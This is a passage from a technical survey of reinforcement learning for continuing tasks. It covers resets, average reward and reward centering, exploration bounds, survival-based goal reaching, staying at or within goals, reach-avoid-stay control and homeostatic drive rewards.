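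Wan and colleagues saw a milder version of this with a penalty of 10 per reset. They compared humanoids trained with SAC to maximize reward up to the first fall with others trained to count reward after it as well. The second group earned more reward per step (8.0, compared with 6.2 for the first group) but needed about 164 resets in 10,000 steps, while the first group needed one or two. Someone who wants a robot to keep walking would prefer the first group, since there may be no one to pick it up when it falls.

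A larger penalty removed most of the conflict in this case. In a separate comparison, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the humanoid's resets from about 215 to 2, with almost no loss of reward from walking. But agents did not always choose well when to reset. When DDPG had to make that choice, its humanoid did worse than a random policy did with automatic resets.

### Average reward

Without an end to the task, a natural score is the *average reward* per step over an unlimited run:

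r(π) = lim (1/n) × E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ], as n grows without bound

Here π is the policy and R₁ to Rₙ are the rewards it earns. If the agent gets 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the criterion equals the long-run share of time the agent spends at the goal. In the earlier example, route A reaches the goal once and scores 0, while route B stays there and scores 1. The criterion has no discount factor, so discounting cannot reverse this order.

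However, the average does not depend on how long the agent takes to reach the goal. An agent that takes a million steps and then stays also scores 1. The *differential value* distinguishes such policies by summing each reward's difference from the average. For a policy that eventually stays at the goal, each step spent away from the goal contributes −1 and each step at the goal contributes 0, so Route B, which arrives at step 4, has a differential value of −4. Ranking policies by average reward and breaking ties by differential value therefore selects the policy that stays at the goal permanently after spending the fewest steps away from it.

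Most algorithms use discounting instead. A discount factor close enough to 1 gives a policy that is also best on average, but it makes learning harder. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, explain why by splitting a state's value into parts:

V(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + differential value of s + a small error

The first part is the same for every state, so it doesn't help the agent choose an action, but it grows quickly as γ approaches 1. In the water tank with a goal of 5 and γ = 0.99, shutting the valve at level 5 is worth 100, and filling for one step before returning is worth 99.01. With γ = 0.999, the values are 1,000 and 999.001. The two values still differ by about 1, but a network now has to detect that difference in numbers ten times larger. Adding 100 to every reward raises the values at γ = 0.99 to around 10,100.

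In Wan and colleagues' experiments, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 usually hurt performance. The four algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their advantage over a random policy on the humanoid walking task, although TD3 and SAC did much better on Swimmer. Adding 100 to every reward caused severe failures in almost every case, and several agents did worse than random. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the failures came from learning rather than from a change in the objective.

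Reward centering removes the large shared part by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. For the tank with γ = 0.99, shutting the valve is then worth 0 and filling is worth −0.99. The simplest estimate is a running average of past rewards, but if the agent learns from old experience, that average may reflect the rewards of an earlier policy. Naik and colleagues therefore also developed a version that updates the estimate using the errors in the agent's value predictions.

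Wan and colleagues tested this version on 15 robot tasks. The average improvement was 158% for SAC, 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3 and 9% for PPO. Almost all of SAC's improvement came from Swimmer, and its average over the other 14 tasks was about 7%. Centering eliminated the harm from the added constant. It also reduced the harm from a large discount factor, but performance was still worse on some tasks. Naik and colleagues, by contrast, had found no lasting loss on smaller problems.

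Centering is harder to apply to a goal-conditioned agent because the agent can hold some goals longer than others. It might spend all its time at one goal and half its time at another, so their average rewards would be 1 and 0.5. Using a single estimate of average reward for both goals would leave part of the offset in place. Centering also assumes that the task continues. If episodes end at the goal, subtracting a constant from each reward can change which policy is best, as it did for routes A and B.

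### Guarantees for a fixed horizon

Most theory on learning before the task is known still assumes episodes of fixed length. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study an agent that explores without any reward and then receives a reward function. They prove that the agent can find a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best possible for any reward function. Ignoring smaller terms, this takes about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions.

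This guarantee is strong because a user can wait until exploration is over to choose a reward, such as one for staying at a goal or within a band. But it covers only H steps from the same range of starting states. The policy has a separate rule for each of those steps and none for step H + 1. The method can also neglect states that the agent is very unlikely to reach within an episode, such as those that follow a rare leak, even though the leak may be almost certain over a year.

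Making H larger helps with discounted wishes. With γ = 0.99, all the rewards after step 459 add up to less than 1 out of a possible 100. But the number of episodes needed rises steeply with H. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that when the environment's behavior can vary with the step number, any method needs at least on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes, and the best known methods match this bound. Doubling the horizon then takes eight times as many episodes, each twice as long, for the same total error.

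Several extensions relax part of this setup. *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2023) still uses episodes, but aims to keep their number from growing with the horizon H in environments that are mixtures of known ones. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) starts each episode where the last one ended, but still scores the agent over a fixed number of steps and gives it a reward to learn from.

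According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), existing algorithms that learn from a single unbroken stream of experience can guarantee the best average reward only if the agent can get from any state to any other. States that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy are exempt. A robot that can't stand up after a fall doesn't meet this condition, because it may never recover from one mistake during learning.

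*A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a guarantee for goal-conditioned agents without resets or a fixed horizon. Its agent explores in one continuous run and can then compute a near-optimal policy for reaching any goal, under any costs above a fixed minimum. The bound depends not on H but on the environment's *diameter*, the average number of steps the best policy needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. But the costs stop when the agent arrives, so the goal is absorbing. For the leaking tank, the result guarantees a quick return to level 5 from any other level, but not that the agent will shut the valve when it gets there.

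## Staying at a goal

An agent may stay at its goal even if its objective ignores everything after arrival, and an agent rewarded for staying may still fall over there, so experiments have to measure arriving and staying separately. JaxGCRL, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks built by Bortkiewicz and colleagues, records both the success rate and the time at goal. One of its robots, the four-legged Ant, is at its goal when its torso is within 0.5 units of a chosen point (*Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, 2026). This test doesn't depend on speed, so an ant that runs through the region succeeds, as does one that stops there.

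Training methods can rank differently by success rate than by time spent at the goal. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared ten ways of training a contrastive critic. One, which they adapted from a method for training language models (DPO), had one of the highest success rates, but its agents tended to leave the goal sooner.

*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) distinguishes between definitions of the goal-reaching task. The agent may have to reach the goal at some point within K steps, which the success rate measures, be at the goal at exactly step K, or pursue a goal that persists indefinitely. These definitions are incompatible, and the difference matters most when the agent must choose between reaching the goal quickly and reaching it reliably.

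### Predicting when the agent will arrive

*SVL* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis to goal-reaching. This branch of statistics studies the time until an event, such as the failure of a machine. Here the event is arrival at the goal, so "survival" means the agent has not arrived yet.

Their model predicts the *hazard* hₜ, the probability that the agent arrives at step t if it has not arrived before. The probability that it is still on its way after step t is then

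Pr(T > t) = (1 − h₀)(1 − h₁) … (1 − hₜ)

Suppose the hazards for the first three steps are 0, 0.2 and 0.25. The probability that the agent has not yet reached the goal is 1 after the first step, 0.8 after the second and 0.6 after the third. It reaches the goal at exactly the third step with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. With γ = 0.9, these steps contribute −(1 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.6) ≈ −2.21 to the value of the starting state.

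Training adjusts the hazards to make the recorded episodes as probable as possible. An episode that reaches the goal at the third step raises the 0.2. If the time limit ends an episode after three steps, before it reaches the goal, the record is *censored*. It shows only that reaching the goal would have taken longer, so it raises the 0.6. The model can therefore learn from failed attempts without bootstrapping.

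The method assumes that the cut-off is independent of how soon the agent would have reached the goal. A time limit satisfies this assumption but a fall doesn't, and Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues leave falls to future work. They also assume that the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, which makes the objective a first-arrival one.

### Why the fastest arrival is at full speed

Under a first-arrival objective, braking wastes time. Suppose a cart is at rest 8 metres from the edge of a target region, with a motor that can change its speed by 1 metre per second every second. If the motor pushes forward all the way, the cart arrives after √(2 × 8) = 4 seconds, moving at 4 metres per second. To arrive at rest, the motor has to push for the first half of the distance and brake for the second, which takes 2√8 ≈ 5.7 seconds. A first-arrival objective scores the first option higher because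 it is 1.7 seconds faster.

Both options are bang-bang control, because the motor always runs at full force. The second has a braking phase only because the cart must arrive at zero speed.

### Requiring several steps in a row

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), by the same group, changes the event that the hazard model predicts to matching k goals on k consecutive steps. In training, the program takes k consecutive positions from a recorded episode and calculates how long the agent took to start matching them. When it updates the policy, it gives the critic the same goal k times, so the critic estimates how soon the agent will begin a stay of k steps. The policy still receives a single goal. With k = 1, the method is the same as the original.

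The table gives the results for networks of 32 layers in episodes of 1,000 steps.

| Robot | Success rate, k = 1 | Time at goal, k = 1 | Time at goal, larger k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 100% | almost none | nearly 600 steps (k = 32) |
| Arm pushing a cube | 90% | almost none | about 800 steps (k = 20) |
| Ant in a maze | 100% | over 800 steps | not needed |

With k = 1, deeper networks made the humanoid and the arm better at reaching the goal but no better at staying there. Going from four layers to 32 raised the humanoid's success rate from below 40% to 100% and the arm's from roughly 40% to 90%, but time at the goal stayed close to zero for both.

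The three machines differ in what happens after a fast arrival. The four-legged ant runs slightly past the target, then turns back and stays. The arm hits the cube so hard that the cube slides past the target. A cube that stops at the target will stay there without help, so the arm only has to push more gently. The humanoid falls when it arrives, and even after a slow arrival it has to keep balancing for as long as it stays.

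The new objective is still a first-arrival objective because it assumes that the episode ends once the agent has completed k steps at the goal, so later steps don't count. The humanoid nevertheless stays for hundreds of steps after training with k = 32. One likely reason is that the policy receives only the current state and the goal, so its actions can't depend on how long the humanoid has been at the goal. If it has learned to stand still in a balanced position, it will do the same at step 500 as at step 5. This argument fails if the state drifts, since a humanoid that leans a little further at every step could complete 32 steps and then fall.

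A small k may have no effect. If the cart's target is 1 metre wide and the motor receives 50 commands a second, the cart crosses the target at full speed in about 12 steps, so it would meet a requirement of k = 8 without braking. With k = 32, it has to spend 0.64 seconds in the target, which limits its average speed there to about 1.6 metres per second if it goes straight through. Because the requirement only limits speed, a machine that has to stop completely may need a large k.

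### How often agents leave

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* also measures how likely an agent is to be away from the goal after completing its k-step stay. The *exit probability* p is the maximum of this likelihood over all steps of the episode. The measurements come from 200 test runs with 16-layer networks.

With k = 1, p was close to 1 for both the arm and the humanoid. The arm's p fell to about 0.30 at k = 4 and to nearly 0 at k = 32. The humanoid's p stayed close to 1 up to k = 8, then fell to about 0.75 at k = 16 and 0.43 at k = 32. This pattern fits the idea that a short stay only limits speed, although balancing is also harder than leaving a cube alone.

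The exit probability gives a lower bound on the average time at goal in an episode of H steps:

time at goal ≥ (1 − p) × (H − average step at which the k-step stay begins)

An agent that never begins such a stay counts as beginning at step H. If the humanoid with p = 0.43 began its stay after 120 steps on average, the bound would be 0.57 × 880 = 502 steps. The 16-layer humanoid spent about half the episode at the goal, and measured times were generally close to the bound.

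The bound can be very loose for an agent that overshoots the goal and returns. Because p is the highest exit probability at any step, an ant that always leaves the goal briefly could have a p close to 1 and a bound close to 0, even if it then spends 800 steps at the goal. A second version of the bound avoids this problem by using a separate exit probability for each step.

The arm's results are less certain than the others. When *ChronoSRL* reran the method on the arm tasks with its published settings, time at goal stayed below 100 steps. The paper suggests this is because the object rarely moves early in training, so in most relabelled examples it is already at the goal. The object reached a goal it was not already at in only 3% to 4% of the examples, while the equivalent figure for the walking tasks was 9% to 34%.

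### Making the stop part of the goal

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, got agents to stay without any reward for staying. In their task, an arm with two joints had to move its fingertip to a random target on a flat surface and remain there. They trained agents with the same algorithm on three versions of the task:

| Version | Reward per step | End of the episode |
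|---|---|---|
| Guiding reward | 1 in the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | after 1,000 steps |
| Contact reward | 1 in the target, 0 elsewhere | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum time | −1 | in the target with near-zero velocity |

In tests of 5,000 steps, agents trained on the minimum-time version reached the target sooner and stayed there longer than agents trained with the contact reward, even though the contact reward directly rewards time in the target and the minimum-time version rewards only a quick finish. The minimum-time agents arrived about three times as fast on an easy version of the task and twice as fast on a hard one. Their extra time in the target increased their reward by over 500. Each result is an average over 30 agents.

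The ending condition explains much of this. A minimum-time agent could finish only by slowing almost to a stop inside the target. Agents from the other two versions had trouble slowing down enough, even though stopping in the target would have earned them the most reward. A perfect learner with the contact reward would also have stayed, so the result reflects what the agents managed to learn.

The minimum-time agents were not trained on what to do after stopping, because the episode ended there. But an arm at rest doesn't go far in one step. One wrong push from the motor, lasting a fiftieth of a second, moves the cart only 0.2 millimetres from rest, while a cart already travelling at 4 metres per second covers 8 centimetres in that time. An agent that leaves the goal slowly is still close to it, in states it often passed through in training, and has learned to return from there.

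Agents trained on the minimum-time version learned more slowly and less evenly, and their success depended on how often an untrained agent reached the target by chance. Vasan and colleagues judged that reaching it about ten times in 20,000 steps was enough. They then trained four real robots from camera images within two to three hours each.

### Which goals an agent can hold

These experiments suggest that an agent that can reach a goal will tend to stay there if it arrives in a state that the machine can hold. A machine's state includes its velocity. The cart can hold any position at zero speed but not at 4 metres per second, although both states satisfy a goal that specifies only the position.

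The rule also applies to goals other than positions. A robot can hold a walking speed of 1 metre per second for as long as it has room and power. It can't hold the goal "in the doorway at 1 metre per second", because at that speed it leaves the doorway. This matters if designers use complete states from recordings of a moving robot as goals. Many of those states will show the robot in mid-stride, and an agent can only pass through them.

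*ChronoSRL* tested velocity goals on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Each goal specified forward, sideways and turning velocities, which the robot had to match within a small error. Two kinds of contrastive agent learned to fall in the commanded direction, which can briefly produce the right velocity but can't sustain it. Their episodes ended within about 40 steps, while a robot that sent no commands of its own lasted 54.

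The *ChronoSRL* agent learned to hold the commanded velocities for most of the episode. When told to walk forward at 1 metre per second, it was off by about 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for the other goal-reaching agents. An agent with a conventional hand-designed reward did better, with an error of 0.07 metres per second. All the goal-reaching agents needed a built-in trotting rhythm to get started, and none learned to walk stably on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot.

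Some states are possible to hold but hard. An upright humanoid at rest will topple without constant small corrections, so the agent also has to practise balancing at the goal.

### Why an occupancy objective can still lead to falls

The contrastive agents' falls are surprising because contrastive learning is supposed to maximize discounted occupancy, which rewards staying at the goal. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this no longer holds when a fall ends the episode.

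Contrastive training draws each goal from later in the same episode. If a robot falls and ends the episode ten steps after an action, the goal for that action can only come from those ten steps. But the example gets the same weight as one from an episode that continued for 500 steps, so training captures where the robot went before the fall but not that the fall cut the episode short.

Li and colleagues call the share of the discounted future that remains the *survival mass*. With L steps left before a fall, it is

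Z = 1 − γᴸ

With γ = 0.99, Z is 0.096 when 10 steps are left and 0.993 when 500 are. Standard training treats both as 1. An action that gets the robot to the goal immediately and then makes it fall can therefore score as well as one that leads to a long stay. Early in training, when nearly every episode ends in a fall, the agent may keep reinforcing the behavior that causes the falls.

The correction weights each training example by its own Z. It also trains a small network to predict Z for any state and action, and adds the logarithm of that prediction to the action's score. This multiplies the estimated occupancy by the share of the future that is likely to remain. The only extra information needed is whether each episode ended in a failure.

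*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali and colleagues, 2025) greatly improved contrastive agents by using much deeper networks. The researchers compared the corrected method with this one, using the same depth for both, 64 layers in most tasks. They also reduced friction to make the walking robots more likely to fall. In episodes of 1,000 steps, the corrected method raised average time at goal from 277 to 684 steps for an ant in the open, from 22 to 266 for a humanoid, and from 8 to 474 for a humanoid on a course with pitfalls.

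The corrected agents spent more time at the goal on average in all 12 tasks. Their success rate fell in five of them, but there they stayed much longer at the goals they reached. In a separate test on the humanoid with 16-layer networks, the agent spent 14 steps at the goal with the uncorrected method. Weighting the examples alone raised this to 28, and adding the survival term alone raised it to 289. Both together gave 297, so nearly all the benefit came from the survival term.

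The correction does little to prevent falls in the distant future. With γ = 0.99, a fall after 500 steps lowers Z by less than 1%, so the agent has little reason to prefer an action that avoids it. A robot meant to stand all day would need a higher discount factor or another objective.

*ChronoSRL* addresses the same problem by predicting time at goal directly. It keeps the hazard model and adds a second prediction, the probability that the agent will be in the goal region at each later step. This probability is zero after a fall. The policy gives more weight to the second prediction the more often episodes end in falls.

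Without that prediction, a 16-layer humanoid still reached the goal in 98% of episodes, but its time at goal dropped from 830 steps to 509. It lost an average of 426 steps per episode after falls, compared with 106 for the full method. Both versions trained with the 32-consecutive-step requirement, which alone did not teach the humanoid to keep its balance.

Better contrastive agents may also spend more time at goals because they reach more of them. In *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026), a contrastive agent chose three actions at once instead of one. Across 11 JaxGCRL tasks, time at goal rose by 111% on average and the success rate by 93%. Since the two rose by similar proportions, most of the extra time at goals probably came from reaching them more often.

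### Holding by repeated reaching

If an agent can't hold its goal, it can still keep returning to it. Suppose that each stay lasts U steps on average and each return takes D steps. Over a long run, the share of time it spends at the goal is

U/(U + D)

In the water tank with a jammed *shut* setting, for example, the level has to move at every step, so each stay at level 5 lasts one step. The shortest time away from 5 is also one step, spent at level 4 or 6. With U = 1 and D = 1, the best policy keeps the agent at its goal half the time.

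The cart does much worse if it keeps arriving at full speed. It coasts across the 1-metre target in 0.25 seconds. On the far side, the motor pushes back at full force, and the cart takes 4 seconds to stop and 4 more to return. With U = 0.25 and D = 8, it spends only 3% of its time at the goal, even though it reaches the goal every time. Unlike the jammed tank, the cart could do far better by braking on the way and then staying at the goal.

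The formula also shows how much faster returns or longer stays would help. If an agent stays for 100 steps and takes ten to return, it spends 91% of its time at the goal. Halving the return time raises this to 95%, and so does doubling the length of the stay. But if the owner can't accept any departure, even 99% is a failure.

When an agent can't return to its goal, D is infinite and the long-run share is zero, however long each stay lasts. A short test can hide this. Suppose a robot starts at its goal, has a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling at each step and can't get up. On average, it would spend about 91% of a 1,000-step test at the goal, but only 0.5% of a million-step run.

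## Keeping a quantity within bounds or near a set point

An owner who wants to keep a tank's water level between 4 and 6 could give a goal-conditioned agent the goal of 5 and hope the level stays close. This may well work, but the owner has asked for a single level instead of a range.

Keeping a quantity within a band permits more states than holding it at a set point, so the agent can act less often. If a tank leaks now and then, an agent that has to hold the level at 5 must work the valve after every leak, but an agent that only has to keep it between 4 and 6 can let it fall from 6 to 4 before acting. Similarly, a rover that must keep its battery above 30% can spend most of its time on other work.

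The band also rules out any exit, whereas an agent with a goal level only loses reward for the time it spends away from that level. Suppose the tank needs rinsing. A quick flush takes the level to 7, above the upper bound, for one step, and a slow rinse holds it at 6, within the band, for three steps. An agent rewarded for each step at level 5 will choose the flush, because it loses one step of reward instead of three.

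Finally, the band applies from the start. A rover with 40% charge might drive to a distant charger, drop to 10% on the way, and then keep its battery full. It has reached a goal and stayed there, but failed to keep the battery above 30%. In temporal logic, the bound has to hold "always", not just from some later moment on.

### Which bounds an agent can keep

A state inside the band is safe only if some action is guaranteed to lead to another safe state. A *controlled invariant set* is a set of states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set forever. In the robust version, the policy must keep it there despite any disturbance up to a given size.

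Suppose the leak can take one unit at any step. Filling at level 4 takes the level to 5, or leaves it at 4 if there is a leak. Shutting the valve at level 5 or 6 loses at most one unit. The band from 4 to 6 is therefore a controlled invariant set. Level 5 alone is not a controlled invariant set, because every valve setting can take the level to 4 or 6. But an agent that fills at 5 and shuts the valve at 6 can guarantee that the level stays at 5 or 6.

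If the leak can take two units, the guarantee no longer holds. At level 4, even filling can leave the level at 3, so 4 is unsafe. Level 5 is then unsafe too, because filling can lead to 4. Level 6 is also unsafe, because shutting the valve can lead to 4 and filling can lead to 7. Removing unsafe states this way until none are left gives the largest controlled invariant set within the band, which control theorists call the *viability kernel*. In this example the kernel is empty because every level in the band is removed.

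When speed matters, the kernel can be much smaller than the band. The cart in the previous section had a target region 1 metre wide and a motor that could change the cart's speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. Stopping from speed v takes v²/2 metres, so a cart d metres from the far edge can stay in the region only if its speed is at most √(2d). At the near edge, the limit is about 1.4 metres per second. A cart that enters at 4 metres per second is outside the kernel, so no policy could keep it in the region.

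The cart enters the kernel fastest by accelerating for 3 seconds and then braking. It crosses the near edge after about 4.6 seconds at 1.4 metres per second and stops at the far edge. It reaches the near edge only 0.6 seconds later than it would at full speed, and about a second sooner than if it stopped there.

### Learning to reach, avoid and stay

A reach-avoid task requires an agent to reach a target set of states without entering another set on the way. A reach-avoid-stay task also requires the agent to stay in the target set once it arrives. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024) train one policy for staying and another for reaching, with the kernel as the reaching policy's target.

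The designer supplies two functions of the state. The function g is positive inside the target set, and l is positive wherever the agent is safe. Their minimum, ḡ, is positive only if the agent is both safe and in the target set.

Training begins with the staying policy. Its value function H is the lowest value of γᵗḡ over all future steps, assuming the best control and the worst disturbances. It satisfies the recursion

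H(x) = min{ ḡ(x), γ max_u min_d H(x′) }

where u is the control, d the disturbance and x′ the next state. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so many good steps can make up for a bad one. Here the minimum prevents that, and a single exit makes H negative. If the agent never leaves, every term is positive, but discounting shrinks the terms towards 0. H is therefore 0 in the kernel and negative everywhere else.

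These zeros create a problem for the reaching policy, which needs a positive value to aim for. Chenevert and colleagues therefore define a new function, H_g, which equals g inside the kernel and H outside it. They then train the reaching policy with the value function

V(x) = min{ l(x), max{ H_g(x), γ max_u min_d V(x′) } }

V is positive if the agent can reach the kernel while staying safe. The paper proves that, without training errors, V is positive for exactly the states from which the whole task is possible.

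In use, the agent follows the reaching policy until H_g becomes positive, then switches to the staying policy. The switch is necessary because the reaching policy has learned only how to enter the kernel. Training with a first-arrival objective likewise doesn't teach an agent to stay at its goal, and the staying policy supplies that behavior.

Two simulations tested the method. In one, an air taxi had to fly to a drop-off point in wind while avoiding a building and two other aircraft. In the other, a tractor had to pull up beside a moving harvester and stay there as the harvester changed speed. The table compares the method with an ordinary reach-avoid policy over 1,000 starting states.

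| Result | Air taxi | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid policy reaches the target safely | 98.9% | 100% |
| Reach-avoid policy reaches it and stays | 0% | 73.5% |
| Reach-avoid-stay method reaches it and stays | 93.0% | 99.3% |

The reach-avoid policy failed because it entered the target region too fast to stay there. In one run, it began to slow the tractor only in the middle of the region, when it needed to brake before entering. The taxi had a high top speed and weak acceleration, so the same mistake made every taxi run fail.

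The starting states somewhat favored the new method because they came from the set of states that it had classified as feasible. Chenevert and colleagues checked this set separately with 2,000 runs of 500 steps, half of which started outside it. Membership in the set correctly predicted success or failure in 95.8% of the taxi runs and 99.4% of the tractor runs.

The method learns one target set at a time, so it is not goal-conditioned. It also requires advance knowledge of the target, the obstacles and the system's dynamics.

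### Small failure rates over long runs

Few trained agents always stay within bounds, and a small chance of failure at each step matters more the longer the task lasts. If an agent has the same chance p of leaving the bounds at every step, the chance that it stays within them for n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Exit chance per step | No exit in 1,000 steps | No exit in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.005% |
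| 0.0001 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 99% |

Time at goal can hide these failures. An agent that is outside the band for one step in 1,000 spends 99.9% of its time inside, but if the band is a boiler's safe pressure range, that one step could be dangerous.

Confirming that the exit chance p is very small takes a long time. To be 95% confident that p is no higher than one in a million, a tester needs to see about three million steps without an exit, because with p at one in a million there is still a 5% chance of seeing no exit in that many steps.

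The air taxi failed in 7% of runs. If those failures were spread evenly over 500 steps, about 23% of runs would last 10,000 steps. If most of them happened on arrival, a taxi that survived arrival would be much more likely to last that long. The success rate is the same in both cases, so a tester also needs to record when each failure happened.

Some disturbances have no upper limit. If every step carries at least some fixed chance of a gust too strong to resist, the system will eventually leave the band under any policy. The designer can then only make the chance of staying for a given time as high as possible. For k remaining steps, the best achievable chance P satisfies

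P_k(x) = max_u E[P_{k−1}(x′)] inside the band, and 0 outside

with P₀ = 1 inside the band. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, treat staying within a set as a special case of a reach-avoid problem with noise. They include the remaining time in the agent's state, which allows standard reinforcement learning algorithms to learn the probability. One of their tests involves a car in a controlled skid, which is unstable and needs constant correction.

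This approach brings back the fixed horizon, so near the end the agent can ignore what happens afterward. An owner who wants the quantity kept within the band indefinitely could use the policy for a long horizon and hold the remaining time constant. The agent would then always act as though it had a long time left, but its behavior might not be optimal.

### Late exits and discounting

Discounting can make a penalty for leaving the band too weak to keep an agent inside it. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 at step 500 lowers the discounted return at the start by only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066. A habit that gains the agent an extra 0.01 now but causes an exit at step 500 therefore raises its return.

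The same thing happens when exits are random. With an exit chance of 0.001 per step and a penalty of 1 for the first exit, the expected discounted penalty is about 0.09. Cutting the exit chance to 0.0001 raises the agent's chance of staying within bounds for 1,000 steps from 37% to 90%, but it lowers the expected penalty by only 0.08, to about 0.01.

Making the penalty 150 times larger would restore its weight at step 500, but at step 1,000 it would still count for less than 0.01. Raising γ to 0.999 works better, because the original penalty is then worth 0.61 at step 500 and 0.37 at step 1,000. However, a higher γ usually makes learning harder, as it did in Wan and colleagues' experiments. Late exits also count for little when the agent earns a reward for every step inside the band.

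Discounting also affects the kernel method. With γ = 0.99, if the agent must leave at step 500 and ḡ then falls to −1, the starting state has an H of at most −0.0066, while a safe state has an H of 0. A neural network with errors of 0.01 can't reliably distinguish the two. Chenevert and colleagues warn that errors in H grow when the training program uses H to learn V. They also found that the staying policy learned best from episodes twice as long as those for the reaching policy.

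### Set points and drives

A bound separates acceptable levels of a quantity from unacceptable ones. A *set point* is a single preferred level, and levels further from it are worse. Animals keep their temperature and blood sugar near set points, a process called homeostasis. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combines homeostasis with reinforcement learning to explain how an animal could learn to do this.

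They define a *drive*, a number that measures how far all the regulated quantities are from their set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the body's internal state, hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, and hᵢ* is its set point. The constants n and m control how steeply the drive grows. The reward for a step is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r_t = D_t − D_{t+1}

For the water tank with a set point of 5, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the squared distance from 5. At level 2, the drive is 9. Filling the tank to 3 lowers the drive to 4, for a reward of 5, and the next two units earn 3 and 1. Another unit takes the level to 6 and earns −1. The reward for adding a unit therefore shrinks as the level rises toward 5 and becomes negative when the level goes past it.

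This reward looks as though it pays only for getting to the set point, since an agent that stays there earns 0 at every step. Adding up the discounted rewards shows that it also covers what happens later. Each later drive appears twice in the sum, once with a minus sign as the result of a step and once with a plus sign as the start of the next step:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Collecting the terms gives

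D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it maximizes its score by minimizing the weighted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point. It also holds for a run that never ends, as long as the drive stays bounded. This reward therefore ranks policies in the same order as a penalty on the drive at every step.

### When regulation becomes a one-time goal

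Without discounting, the result is very different. Over a fixed episode of T steps, every drive between the first and the last cancels, which leaves

D₀ − D_T

Only the final state matters, so the continuing wish has become a one-time goal of being at the set point at step T.

Suppose the tank starts at level 3 and the episode lasts eight steps. One agent fills it to 5 in two steps and keeps it there. Another empties it and then refills it, reaching 5 on the last step. Without discounting, both earn 4. With γ = 0.9, the first earns 3.9 and the second earns −2.4.

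Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal must discount future rewards to keep its body stable. This follows from defining reward as a reduction in drive. A designer can instead penalize the agent at every step by the current drive, D. An agent that maximizes its average reward under this penalty will keep the drive low without any discounting. Maximizing the average drive reduction wouldn't work, because that average is 0 for every policy that keeps the drive bounded.

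Discounting doesn't fix the weakness with late failures either. If the tank drifts to level 2 at step 500 and stays there, the drive remains at 9, but with γ = 0.99 this lowers the agent's score by only about 0.06.

The treatment of the end of an episode matters too. If the learning program treats step T as the end of the task, the discounted score is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2) D_{T−1}) − γ^(T−1) D_T

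The last term equals what the agent would lose if the drive stayed at D_T forever. Ending an episode therefore has the same effect on the score as freezing the drive at its last value. An agent that empties the tank just after the cut-off gets the same score as one that keeps it at level 5 for years. Pardo and colleagues recommend estimating the value beyond a time limit, which avoids this problem.

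### Prices, limits and one-sided drives

A drive penalizes deviations but doesn't forbid any of them. Suppose the set point is 5, and one policy always keeps the tank at level 6, while another keeps it at 5 for 19 steps out of 20 and lets it jump to 8 on the other. With a squared drive, the average is 1 for the steady policy and 0.45 for the jumping policy. The jumping policy therefore scores better in the long run, even though it leaves the band from 4 to 6 once every 20 steps and the steady policy never does.

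A steeper drive can reverse this. If the drive is the fourth power of the distance, the jumping policy's average drive rises to about 4, while the steady policy's stays at 1. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, which makes the drive for a single quantity grow faster than the distance. Their agents therefore prefer frequent small deviations to rare large ones. But no such choice rules out large deviations, since a large enough benefit elsewhere can still outweigh the penalty.

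Extra rewards can also move the level the agent keeps. Keramati and Gutkin use this to model overeating, by adding a bonus for tasty food to the reward for reducing hunger. With a squared drive and a bonus b for each portion of size k, the agent behaves as though its set point were higher by b/(2k). A bonus of 2 for every unit of water would make the agent fill the tank to 6 instead of 5. If the agent could also drain the tank, it could collect the bonus repeatedly by draining and refilling it.

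Some needs have only one bad side. A rover with a full battery shouldn't run it down to get back to a set point of 30%. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, make a similar point about an animal that has eaten enough, and suggest counting only the shortfall. The rover's drive would then be max(0, 30 − charge). Two one-sided drives make a band:

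D = max(0, 4 − level) + max(0, level − 6)

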